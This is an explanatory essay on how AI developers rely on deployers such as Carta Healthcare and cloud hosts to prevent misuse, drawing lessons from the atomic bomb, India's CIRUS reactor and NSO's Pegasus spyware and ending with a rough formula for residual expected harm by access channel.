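# How AI developers depend on deployers to prevent misuse, and the safeguards that reduce that dependence

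## Who stands between an AI model and its effects

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models that other organisations build into products or use in their own work. The company that trained a model rarely deals with the people those products affect. The businesses and public bodies in between largely determine whether someone uses the model to cause harm and whether anyone notices. The developer has to decide how much to rely on them and what safeguards to put in place for when they fail.

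One such business, Carta Healthcare, sells hospitals a product called Lighthouse, which helps them report to clinical registries, databases of standardised facts about patients with the same diagnosis or procedure. Anthropic's model Claude reads the patient's records and proposes an answer to each registry question, and a trained reader of medical charts, called an abstractor, accepts or corrects it. According to Anthropic's *How Carta Healthcare gets AI to reason like a clinical abstractor* (2026), Carta supports more than 125 hospitals. It gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs models from several developers. Anthropic, AWS, Carta and the hospital therefore form a chain of four organisations.

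Anthropic sees almost nothing of what happens in the hospital, because AWS runs the models in accounts that AWS staff operate and the models' developers cannot enter. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does set rules for customers who come through cloud providers and for the end users of products that contain Claude. Anthropic can also withdraw a model. In June 2026 it asked AWS to revoke all users' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Withdrawal is a blunt safeguard because it cuts off careful customers along with careless ones.

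AWS could see much more, but for many models it chooses not to look. AWS's *Data retention* commits the company to keeping no prompts or outputs from Claude Opus 4.8, for example. AWS stores all traffic for the newer Fable 5 models for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what an automated detector flags, but it passes nothing to Anthropic. At first, Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let Anthropic itself keep and review their prompts. InfoQ collected objections from health care and from European firms, who had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed with AWS. AWS may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or ignores its questions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for their own inputs and outputs and for those of their end users.

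Carta is that customer. It sees the records and the proposed answers, writes the instructions that go to Claude, and can change those instructions the same day an abstractor spots a mistake. It also needed approval from the hospitals' own AI review boards before it could sell to them, as Anthropic's *Carta Healthcare cuts clinical data processing time by 66% with Claude* describes.

The hospital sees the patient and has the simplest remedy of anyone in the chain, since the person checking an AI's answer can reject it. Where AI advises on treatment, the hospital and its doctors also carry much of the responsibility. An interviewee told Medical Economics (2026) that several US states hold the medical professional ultimately responsible for approving or denying an AI recommendation, and that many vendors' contracts contain broad disclaimers. The law is far from settled. In a talk reported in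 Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine, expected the courts to largely define inappropriate use and advised hospitals to negotiate who bears liability. Hospitals may also need to negotiate access to records. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* points out that a hospital cannot investigate an adverse event if its vendor controls the relevant logs. Hospitals and doctors therefore know how the model is used and carry much of the blame for that use, but the developer has the power to change or withdraw the model.

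### Roles, channels and safeguards

A developer is an organisation that trains a model and first makes it available. A deployer puts a model to use in its own product, service or operations. Carta and the hospital that runs Lighthouse on its own charts are both deployers. The user is the person or program that gives the deployed model its tasks, in this case the abstractor. When AWS hosts Claude for other people, it is the developer's cloud partner, which doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles.

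One organisation can hold several roles. Anthropic deploys its own model when it offers the Claude app to the public. A deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on data the deployer chooses) becomes a developer of the altered version, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024).

Misuse is any use of a model, by a deployer, a user or an intruder, that causes serious harm or breaks the law or the developer's terms. This is broader than "malicious use", which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits to use intended to cause harm. For example, misuse includes a company's neglectful use of a model that endangers children.

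Models reach deployers through three channels. Under hosted access, the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers send requests to it, as Carta does. A private installation puts the model inside the customer's network, or a classified one, where the developer may see little of its use. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, and anyone can then run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. The developer's control shrinks roughly in that order, although a developer whose model is hosted on Bedrock can see almost as little of its use as under a private installation.

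Technical safeguards are measures inside or around a model that stop harmful use. Refusal training adjusts the model so that it declines certain requests. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. Monitoring analyses many requests together, often afterwards, to find patterns that no single request would reveal. With vetted access, a developer offers a risky capability only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

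Developers stack these measures so that one may catch what another misses. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Some deployers also start with less protection than others. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, reports that most closed models offered over the internet come with some filters, whereas a firm that builds on an open model has to find and add its own.

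### What the deployer knows and what it does

Refusal training and filters work on the content of a request, which is often not enough to determine whether the request is harmful. A question about where to find matches is ordinary from an adult with a gas stove but alarming from a small child talking to a toy. The deployer knows whether its product is a toy for small children, but the developer usually cannot tell from the question.

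Commenters on how to divide accountability gave NTIA good arguments on both sides. Developers make the critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge of the model. But its effects depend on the setting, some risks appear only after deployment, and deployers may alter the model for better or worse. NTIA concluded that information should flow in both directions, with developers telling deployers the intended uses and deployers reporting the actual effects. Carta's experience is a small example of what deployers can learn. A registry asks for the patient's weight before an operation, but the latest weight in the file may date from two days after it. Abstractors know not to use that figure, so Carta's engineers include the procedure's start time with the question. General testing of Claude would probably not have revealed the need for this.

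A deployer that knows the setting has the means to prevent misuse, but not necessarily the motive. According to Norhashim's summary of a Singapore discussion, *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, developers want to market their models without significant liability for what deployers do with them, and deployers want no liability for factors beyond their control. Each side can sincerely consider a given risk the other's responsibility.

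Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied engineers who build software on models that someone else has trained. These engineers mostly work for deployers, in the sense used above. The researchers interviewed 18 of them for about an hour each, surveyed another 86, and sorted 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, by type of failure.

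Of the survey respondents, 87% rated malicious use of their software as a very or extremely important concern, and 81% said the same of irresponsible or unintended use. Safety practices were less consistent. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing their model for safety, but only seven described monitoring its inputs and outputs, and only three described working out who the users would be and what would be sensitive for them, which the deployer is best placed to do. The survey respondents also tested less often for misuse than for bad behaviour by the model itself (2.94 against 3.22 on a four-point frequency scale, a moderate difference). Collecting users' feedback about safety ranked last among the practices in the survey, and about one respondent in eight never did it.

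Developers count on deployers to monitor how a model is used, but eight of the 18 interviewees said they in turn relied on the companies upstream to have followed good safety practice. This is partly because they lack resources. Respondents named staff shortages and poor model documentation as their top difficulties, and one interviewee complained that "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." Rules for handling data also varied. One engineer's employer required encryption before any dataset was moved, while a small team elsewhere had a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office.

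Malicious use was involved in 27.7% of the incidents, and irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance on a model's output, in 30.9%. Some incidents counted in more than one category. Yet irresponsible use received the lowest importance score of the eight concerns in the survey. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the database relies on public submissions, so its percentages reflect what people report, and the researchers did not link the incidents to the engineers they had questioned. The interview sample was also small. The team contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but only 13 took part, and the team added five from its own network. Engineers who did not mention a practice may still follow it, but people who volunteer an hour to be interviewed are perhaps more careful than average.

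A more recent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), found a similar pattern among programmers who use AI coding agents, which write code and run commands. About 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands. Greater concern was associated with a few privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details from a request, but not with greater use of a safeguard in any of the 80 pairings of a concern with a safeguard. Programmers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than other respondents did, for six of the seven types of action. A developer can therefore learn little about what a customer does from the concern about safety that the customer expresses.

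### How reliance on a deployer fails

A deployer may intend harm from the start, signing up under a plausible description, or none, and using the model for fraud or an attack. Getting access can be very easy. Futurism reported that when the consumer group PIRG tested the sign-up process at five developers, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions and required little beyond an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models, and a deployer planning misuse could lie in response.

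Carelessness is a different problem, because the deployer has nothing to hide and may believe its product is safe. The Singapore toymaker FoloToy sold a talking teddy bear, Kumma, that ran on an OpenAI model. PIRG's researchers got it to explain how to find and light matches and to talk at length about sex. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, but only after PIRG had published its findings. OpenAI offers its customers tools for detecting harmful content, but FoloToy told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead.

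Accounts of what happened next conflict. Futurism reported that the bear was back on sale in less than two weeks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, after FoloToy conducted a short safety audit. AFP found that FoloToy's website listed Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The suspension was brief if Futurism is right, whereas AFP's account would mean that FoloToy simply changed supplier.

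Even an honest and careful deployer can lose control of its access to an intruder. In April 2026 a group of outsiders was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier leak, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. The weak point in this case was a supplier, but a deployer's stolen password would also let an intruder in, and a developer watching the traffic may not be able to tell the intruder from a customer who is misusing the model.

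The remaining failure can occur without deception, neglect or theft, when a deployer changes its purpose or leadership after the developer has come to rely on it. The deployer may get new owners or a new minister, or move a product built for one market into another, while the contract and passwords stay the same. Checks at the outset cannot catch this, since everything the deployer said at the time may have been true. The parties may also come to disagree openly about what the model is for, as Anthropic and the US Department of War did over military use of Claude (Fortune, June 2026).

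A developer that wants to guard against all four has to make several decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. It can start with the record of earlier developers who relied on other people's restraint, and use it to judge whether a particular deployer can be relied on. It then chooses the channel, decides which customers get access, and writes terms it can enforce. Once the model is in use, the developer has to detect misuse and respond to it, and outsiders audit both the deployer and the developer. Someone has to be legally responsible when these measures fail. Government customers need separate consideration because a state can change the law a contract depends on. The developer can tell how much it is still taking on trust only after it has worked through all of these steps.

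## What happened when earlier developers relied on others' restraint

Three earlier suppliers of dangerous technology counted on someone else to limit its use: the physicists who built the atomic bomb, the Canadian government when it gave India a research reactor, and NSO Group, the Israeli company that sells the Pegasus spyware. Historians, journalists and courts have studied these cases closely because the recipients did things that at least some of the suppliers had not wanted. Recipients who keep their word attract less attention, so we can learn more from these cases about how reliance fails than about how often it fails.

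### The atomic bomb in 1945

The Manhattan Project, the secret US wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, never promised its scientists a say over the weapon's use. Many of them assumed it was for defence against Germany, which they feared would build a bomb first and leave the United States able to defend itself only by striking back in kind. Leo Szilard wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, had written in an April 1945 report for the new president, Harry Truman, that "The target is and was always expected to be Japan" (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*).

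The scientists could see little of this planning. Groves told each worker only what the job required, and many did not know they were making a bomb. On 1 June the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators who advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a group at the project's Chicago laboratory heard of this conclusion and soon set up its own committee on the bomb's use, led by the physicist James Franck.

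Ten days after the Interim Committee's decision, Franck, Hughes and colleagues proposed in *The Franck Report* (1945) that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could still use the bomb on Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. Their argument was mostly strategic. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement against a nuclear arms race, and they expected other nations to catch up in three or four years. If no agreement was possible, they thought it better to delay the race by revealing nothing.

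Szilard's petition of 17 July, which 69 colleagues also signed, asked for less. It asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. It also asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding, even if Japan refused. The petition conceded that atomic attacks might well be effective.

Neither document changed the plan. The Interim Committee asked its panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, about the first use of the bomb. The panel replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. It added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in the matter and no special competence in politics or military affairs. The committee agreed with the panel on 21 June.

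Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, and he did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

Historians still disagree about whether the bombings were justified, so this is not a clear case of misuse. They also disagree about how much Truman decided. Burr cites Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, who argue that Truman made a real choice between diplomacy and warfare, and Robert Norris, who describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. Truman may not have understood those plans. He wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one", but the Interim Committee had preferred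 a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, interprets the diary entry as a sincere mistake.

The scientists clearly had no control over how the bomb was used. The Army owned the material and the weapons, and by that summer it no longer needed the dissenters' cooperation. The dissenters also could not appeal to the public, because the Franck Report was secret and showing it to an unauthorised person was a crime. Stimson, who had authority, achieved some restraint by persuading Truman to keep Kyoto off the target list. Groves later said the city would otherwise have been the first one bombed.

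After Nagasaki, the president took tighter control of the bomb's use. On 10 August Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready. The Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. The petition's signers gained no such control. Few of them continued in weapons work, and many could not get security clearance.

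Franck and colleagues had also considered what would restrain governments after the war. They wrote that "No paper agreement can be sufficient" and suggested rationing uranium ore or keeping exact accounts of every pound mined. An official US study, *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), expressed little hope for an agency that merely policed nations whose only other restraint was a promise. It went further and proposed that an international body carry out the dangerous activities itself. Governments never adopted that plan.

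However, countries had sometimes refrained from using a weapon even without inspectors. The Franck Report pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and that polls showed the public would oppose their use even to speed up victory over Japan. Fear of retaliation probably also discouraged their use. But unlike poison gas, the atomic bomb was known to almost nobody outside the project.

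### The CIRUS reactor and India's 1974 test

A decade later, Canada gave India a research reactor, relying on India's pledge to use it only for peaceful purposes. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive record of their agreement, describes this pledge. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run, under a similar pledge. The pledges mattered because this kind of reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which can be chemically separated and used in a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects nuclear facilities around the world, did not yet exist.

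In February 1960 Canada's representative in Delhi set out the checks in a letter to Prime Minister Nehru. India would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although the representative admitted that nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made with Indian fuel in the same reactor.

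*Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records a meeting at which a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed the letter in confidence to a US official. The official replied that to him it meant "the Canadians had no safeguards". Williamson said off the record that he disagreed completely with the terms. He explained that Canada was so deeply involved by the time safeguards came up that it had to accept whatever terms it could get. If it had refused, India would have finished the reactor with its own fuel, and the Canadians feared that the reactor would then fail and damage their country's prestige. Canada had lost most of its bargaining power before the reactor started up.

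In 1968, Canadian inspectors found a warning sign in India's irradiation of some fuel only lightly, which leaves plutonium better suited to weapons. They told US diplomats that the reactor could make up to 12 kilograms of such plutonium a year, as Firstpost reported from declassified documents. India did not accept that using this capability would break the agreement. It insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The United States told India in 1970 that it would not regard even a "peaceful" nuclear explosive as a permitted use of plutonium from the reactor. When India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, the two governments had openly disagreed about the meaning of the pledge for four years.

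The plutonium for the test came from CIRUS. India called the test a peaceful explosion but later admitted it had tested a weapon design, as the nuclear policy analyst Joseph Cirincione noted in a report covered by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. US intelligence had failed to predict the test. Its own review found that analysts each assumed "the other guy" was mainly responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*.

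Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not switch off the reactor, which ran until 2010 and made much of the plutonium for India's weapons. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for later sales. The US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (Leventhal, 2005) attributes to the CIRUS affair. The act required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, not just of the items they were buying from the US, a condition known as "full-scope safeguards". The Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992.

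Under these safeguards, a country declares how much nuclear material it holds at each site and reports every change. IAEA inspectors compare these records with what they count and measure, and they use seals and cameras to detect material being moved between visits. The CIRUS terms, by contrast, left the recipient to inspect itself.

Nuclear safeguards have worked well for declared material but less well for everything else. Most countries under full-scope safeguards have never been caught diverting material to a weapon. But Iraq passed inspections at its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it.

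Safeguards failed differently in North Korea, where they detected a problem but did not stop it. In 1992 inspectors found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea restricted their access, withdrew in 2003 from the treaty that bound it to inspections, and tested a bomb in 2006. The suppliers have also been less strict at times, and in 2008 their group exempted India from the full-scope condition.

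Canada's later sales to India show another limit of inspections, which can track fuel rods but not what engineers learn. Canada supplied India with power reactors under safeguards that continued to apply to those reactors, but India also built several similar reactors without safeguards. The Canadian campaign group CCNR argued in the 1990s that what Indian engineers learned from the inspected reactors was clearly transferable to the unsafeguarded ones.

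### NSO Group and Pegasus

Pegasus gives its operator access to a phone's contents and can infect the phone without the owner clicking on anything. NSO licenses it to governments for fighting crime and terrorism. The company relies on vetting before a sale, contract terms, and the Israeli government's export licences to prevent misuse.

NSO has long said that its customers operate Pegasus themselves and that it does not see whom they target. Its own reports suggest that it rarely supervises them closely. After one investigation in 2024, it required a customer to accept monitoring, undergo human rights training and give more information about its use of the system, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*. These requirements would hardly have been penalties if NSO routinely supervised its customers that closely.

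Many of the known targets were neither criminals nor terrorists. Between June 2020 and November 2021, someone used Pegasus at least 226 times against staff of El Faro, an independent news outlet in El Salvador. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks became more frequent in the days before El Faro published major investigations. Amnesty International found in 2025 that two journalists in Serbia had been targets. In Israel itself, the State Comptroller confirmed in January 2026 that police had used spyware without approval, four years after the newspaper Calcalist first reported it.

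By its own account, NSO did sometimes act. In 2021 it said it had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016, at a cost of $100 million, and had ended relations with five more over wider human rights concerns. It reported suspending or terminating six government customers in 2022 and 2023, losing $57 million in revenue. In 2024 it opened three investigations, cut off one customer, and turned down more than $20 million of new business. Since NSO did not name the customers, outsiders cannot check whether it acted on the worst cases or how long it took. Villpress' *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* noted that NSO's latest report, published in January 2026, contains no such figures.

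The strongest pressure on NSO has come from outside. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist with a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The department therefore refuses licences to export listed US technology to NSO unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. NSO was still on the list in June 2026.

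WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in October 2019, accusing it of using WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus on users' phones. NSO claimed immunity as an agent of foreign governments. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2021, calling it an "easy case" because merely licensing Pegasus and providing technical support did not make NSO immune, according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021). WhatsApp won on liability in late 2024, and a jury awarded it damages in 2025.

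In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The ban may matter more than the money, because NSO had warned the court that losing access to WhatsApp could "force NSO out of business", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted. NSO has appealed against the liability findings, the ban and the damages.

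Enforcing the ban has been difficult. In June 2026, WhatsApp asked the court to hold NSO in contempt for new attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links. Its evidence came from one Meta investigator, who found 23 accounts with technical and behavioural signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp withheld details of how he found them because publishing its methods would help spyware companies avoid detection. In October, Hamilton ruled that the evidence was not clear and convincing and that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting it (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

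The El Faro journalists have had less success than WhatsApp. They wanted NSO to delete the information taken from their phones and name the customer responsible, but a California judge dismissed their case in September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. They intend to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

### How far the cases apply to AI

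A supplier has the most influence before the recipient gets what it wants. The Chicago scientists objected only about a month before the first test of the bomb, and Canada negotiated safeguards when it was already committed to the reactor. After 1974, Canada could stop helping but could not recall what it had supplied. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights ends up in the same position, whereas one that hosts its model can withdraw it.

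NSO is the closest precedent for hosted access, since it could disconnect customers and sometimes did. Its record suggests that this power is of limited use unless the supplier finds out about misuse and is willing to lose the revenue. A developer that hosts its own model can detect misuse more easily than NSO because it can examine the requests, but one whose model runs on Amazon's Bedrock may see as little of its customers' activity as NSO says it does. Nothing about AI makes it easier to give up the revenue from a large customer.

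Even when a developer hosts its own system, it and its customer can disagree about what the agreed purpose means. India and the United States interpreted the same words about peaceful use differently. A government that buys Pegasus can also decide for itself whom to treat as a criminal or terrorist. AI developers face the same problem when they sell to governments, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War illustrates.

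AI developers may also get less help from outsiders. Much of what the public knows about Pegasus comes from researchers who examined infected phones, and from WhatsApp, which saw attacks pass through its servers. But a fraudulent email written with an AI model may contain nothing to show which model wrote it, or that one was used at all. The victim and outside investigators would then have no reason to contact the developer, and the developer's own monitoring might be the only way to trace the email to a customer.

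## Judging whether a deployer can be relied on

Canada had little besides India's word that India would use the reactor for peaceful purposes. A developer will usually want better grounds for relying on a deployer before supplying it. Philosophers who write about trust have drawn a distinction that helps in finding such grounds.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people means relying on their good will. We can also rely on people for other reasons. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. In another of Baier's examples, someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves. Customers who no longer trust their fellow shoppers may still rely on those shoppers' fear of the new security guards, and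 on the shopkeeper's concern for profit.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, later philosophers mostly agree that trust is reliance plus something else, but disagree about what. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley thought motives didn't matter, and that I trust you to do something if I believe that you have a commitment to do it and that you will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. Colleagues might come to rely on the leftovers even though that person hasn't promised them any.

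Hawley's account fits a supply contract well. A deployer that accepts the usage policy has made a commitment, and the developer can tell, without guessing at motives, when the deployer breaks it. An objection by Andrew Kirton also applies. He describes a sailor in the water after a shipwreck who trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and felt betrayed when they did their duty. A deployer can likewise comply with every clause and still do something the developer was counting on it not to do.

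A deployer's goodwill is a poor basis for a developer's decision, partly because it is hard to observe, since a fraudster can be as friendly as anyone else during sign-up. Goodwill also belongs to particular people, who may leave while the deployer keeps its access. And well-meaning people can still fail to keep passwords safe or overstep their role. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it, which is untrustworthy behaviour in a babysitter even if she means well.

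The most important reason is that misuse usually hurts people other than the developer. In Baier's examples, people who trust others risk their own safety or belongings. A developer that trusts a deployer puts strangers at risk, such as the people who will receive the fraudulent emails, and they never agreed to it. The developer therefore owes them better grounds for that trust than a good impression of the deployer.

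The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, beyond some point, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we can be said to trust them. This would matter between friends, but a developer can do without trust in this sense. Deployers may still take close monitoring as an insult, which the developer can soften by monitoring all of them alike.

### Five questions about a deployer

Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, proposes that regulators look beyond the model to the institution using it: its incentives, its readiness, its accountability, and whether anyone keeps watching after deployment. A developer deciding about a single customer can ask something similar:

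1. Does the deployer have an interest in behaving well?
2. Is it able to?
3. Can the developer, or someone who would tell it, see misuse?
4. Can the developer withdraw access in time?
5. How bad is the worst harm, and how much of it could anyone reverse?

The deployers in the cases below are invented. Each of them looks sound in most respects.

A deployer can have reason to behave well because of the law, its reputation or a wish to keep access to the model. Staff at some AI companies acknowledged in interviews for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) that the US Defense Department, unlike their commercial customers, had ethical principles backed by legal obligations, such as the law of armed conflict. Wanting to keep access is a weaker motive, because it only gives a deployer reason to avoid misuse that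 the developer would notice.

The organisation and its staff may also have different interests. Suppose a debt-collection agency fears fines and bad publicity but pays its collectors a bonus for every debt they recover, and the collectors start using the model to write threatening letters. The agency's directors could have sincerely told the developer that they had every reason to prevent this. The developer would have learned more by asking how the agency pays its collectors.

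A deployer with good intentions may still be unable to prevent misuse. Suppose a small charity runs an advice line for refugees, and nobody there would misuse a model. But the volunteers share one password, and a thief steals a former volunteer's laptop. The thief now has the charity's access and benefits from its reputation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, and the law does not always compensate for this. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act does not require deployers of high-risk systems to take cybersecurity measures to protect the underlying models from theft. The developer could still serve the charity, but it should give each volunteer a separate login and cap the charity's usage.

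A law firm would do better on both counts, because it has a reputation to protect and good security. But its duty of confidentiality leads it to insist that nobody outside the firm read its requests. If a partner used the model to fabricate evidence, the developer could not search for his requests without reading those of his honest colleagues. The developer might let the firm monitor itself, roughly as Canada let India do, or ask it to accept an automated filter that reports only suspicious requests. Either way, the developer gives up some of its ability to see misuse, and it should treat that as a drawback even though the firm's reasons are good.

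Withdrawing a model is hardest when a trustworthy institution changes. For example, a national tax authority with independent auditors and a long record of restraint might install a model on its own computers to find fraudulent returns. If a new government replaces the director two years later, and the new director orders staff to search the finances of opposition donors, the developer can end the contract and stop sending updates, but the installed copy will keep working.

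If the developer had hosted the model, it could have cut the authority off within hours, provided it was willing to confront a government. Such a confrontation can harm the developer. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) cites press reports that the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The developer should repeat its questions whenever a deployer's owners, leaders or purposes change, and should choose the channel on the assumption that they will change.

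Finally, a university laboratory that designs vaccines might do well on all of the first four questions. Its scientists are careful, its security is good, and the developer hosts the model and checks the logs. But the model's help in predicting how a virus might evade immunity could also help a rogue scientist or an intruder start an epidemic, and cutting off access to the model would not stop the virus from spreading. When the potential harm is this large, the developer may have to withhold the most dangerous capability even from a customer it has no reason to doubt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that laws in California and New York define catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

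### Estimating the harm that remains

A developer can combine its answers in a rough estimate:

residual expected harm = p × (1 − d × r) × H

Here p is the chance of serious misuse in a given year, which depends mostly on the deployer's interest and ability. H is the harm the misuse would do if nobody intervened, d is the chance that the developer detects the misuse in time to act, and r is the share of the harm that withdrawing access would then prevent. On average, detection and withdrawal prevent a share d × r of the harm, leaving 1 − d × r.

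Suppose p is 2% and H is $500 million. Without detection or withdrawal, the expected harm is $10 million a year. The table shows how much of that harm would remain under each channel, using invented values for d and r.

| Channel | d | r | Share of harm prevented | Residual expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 0.8 | 0.9 | 72% | $2.8 million |
| Private installation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% | $9.5 million |
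| Open weights | n/a | n/a | 0% | $10 million |

Detection and withdrawal each do little without the other. If the developer of the privately installed model detected all misuse but could still prevent only half the harm, $5 million of expected harm would remain. The choice of customer matters more when the developer has little control afterwards. For expected harm to be as low as $2.8 million, the private customer's yearly chance of misuse would have to be about 0.6% instead of 2%.

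The example understates the risk of open weights by keeping p at 2%, since a developer that publishes weights supplies everyone who downloads them. Anterola and colleagues adjust expected harm for how a developer releases a model, using a multiplier of 1 for public access through the developer's interface and a lower one for vetted access. The multiplier can exceed 1 for open weights because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety measures. They chose the multipliers for illustration and say that their evidence on cyber risk is weakest on how much release conditions matter. For biological risk, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold.

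The value of p is hardly better known. A new customer has no record, and even a long clean record is weak evidence, since a deployer with a 2% yearly chance of serious misuse has about an 82% chance of going ten years without any. Expert estimates are of limited help. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had nine cybersecurity experts estimate how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, discuss their differences and estimate again. The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they published so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

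The formula is likewise useful for comparing channels, even when p is poorly known. If p could be anything from 0.2% to 20%, a private installation leaves between $950,000 and $95 million of expected harm a year, which is too wide a range for the developer to decide whether to supply the customer. But hosted access leaves less expected harm whatever p is, as long as p and H are the same for each channel. The values of d and r also need care, since people planning the worst misuse are likely to hide it best. A detection rate that the developer measured on clumsy fraudsters would be too high for them.

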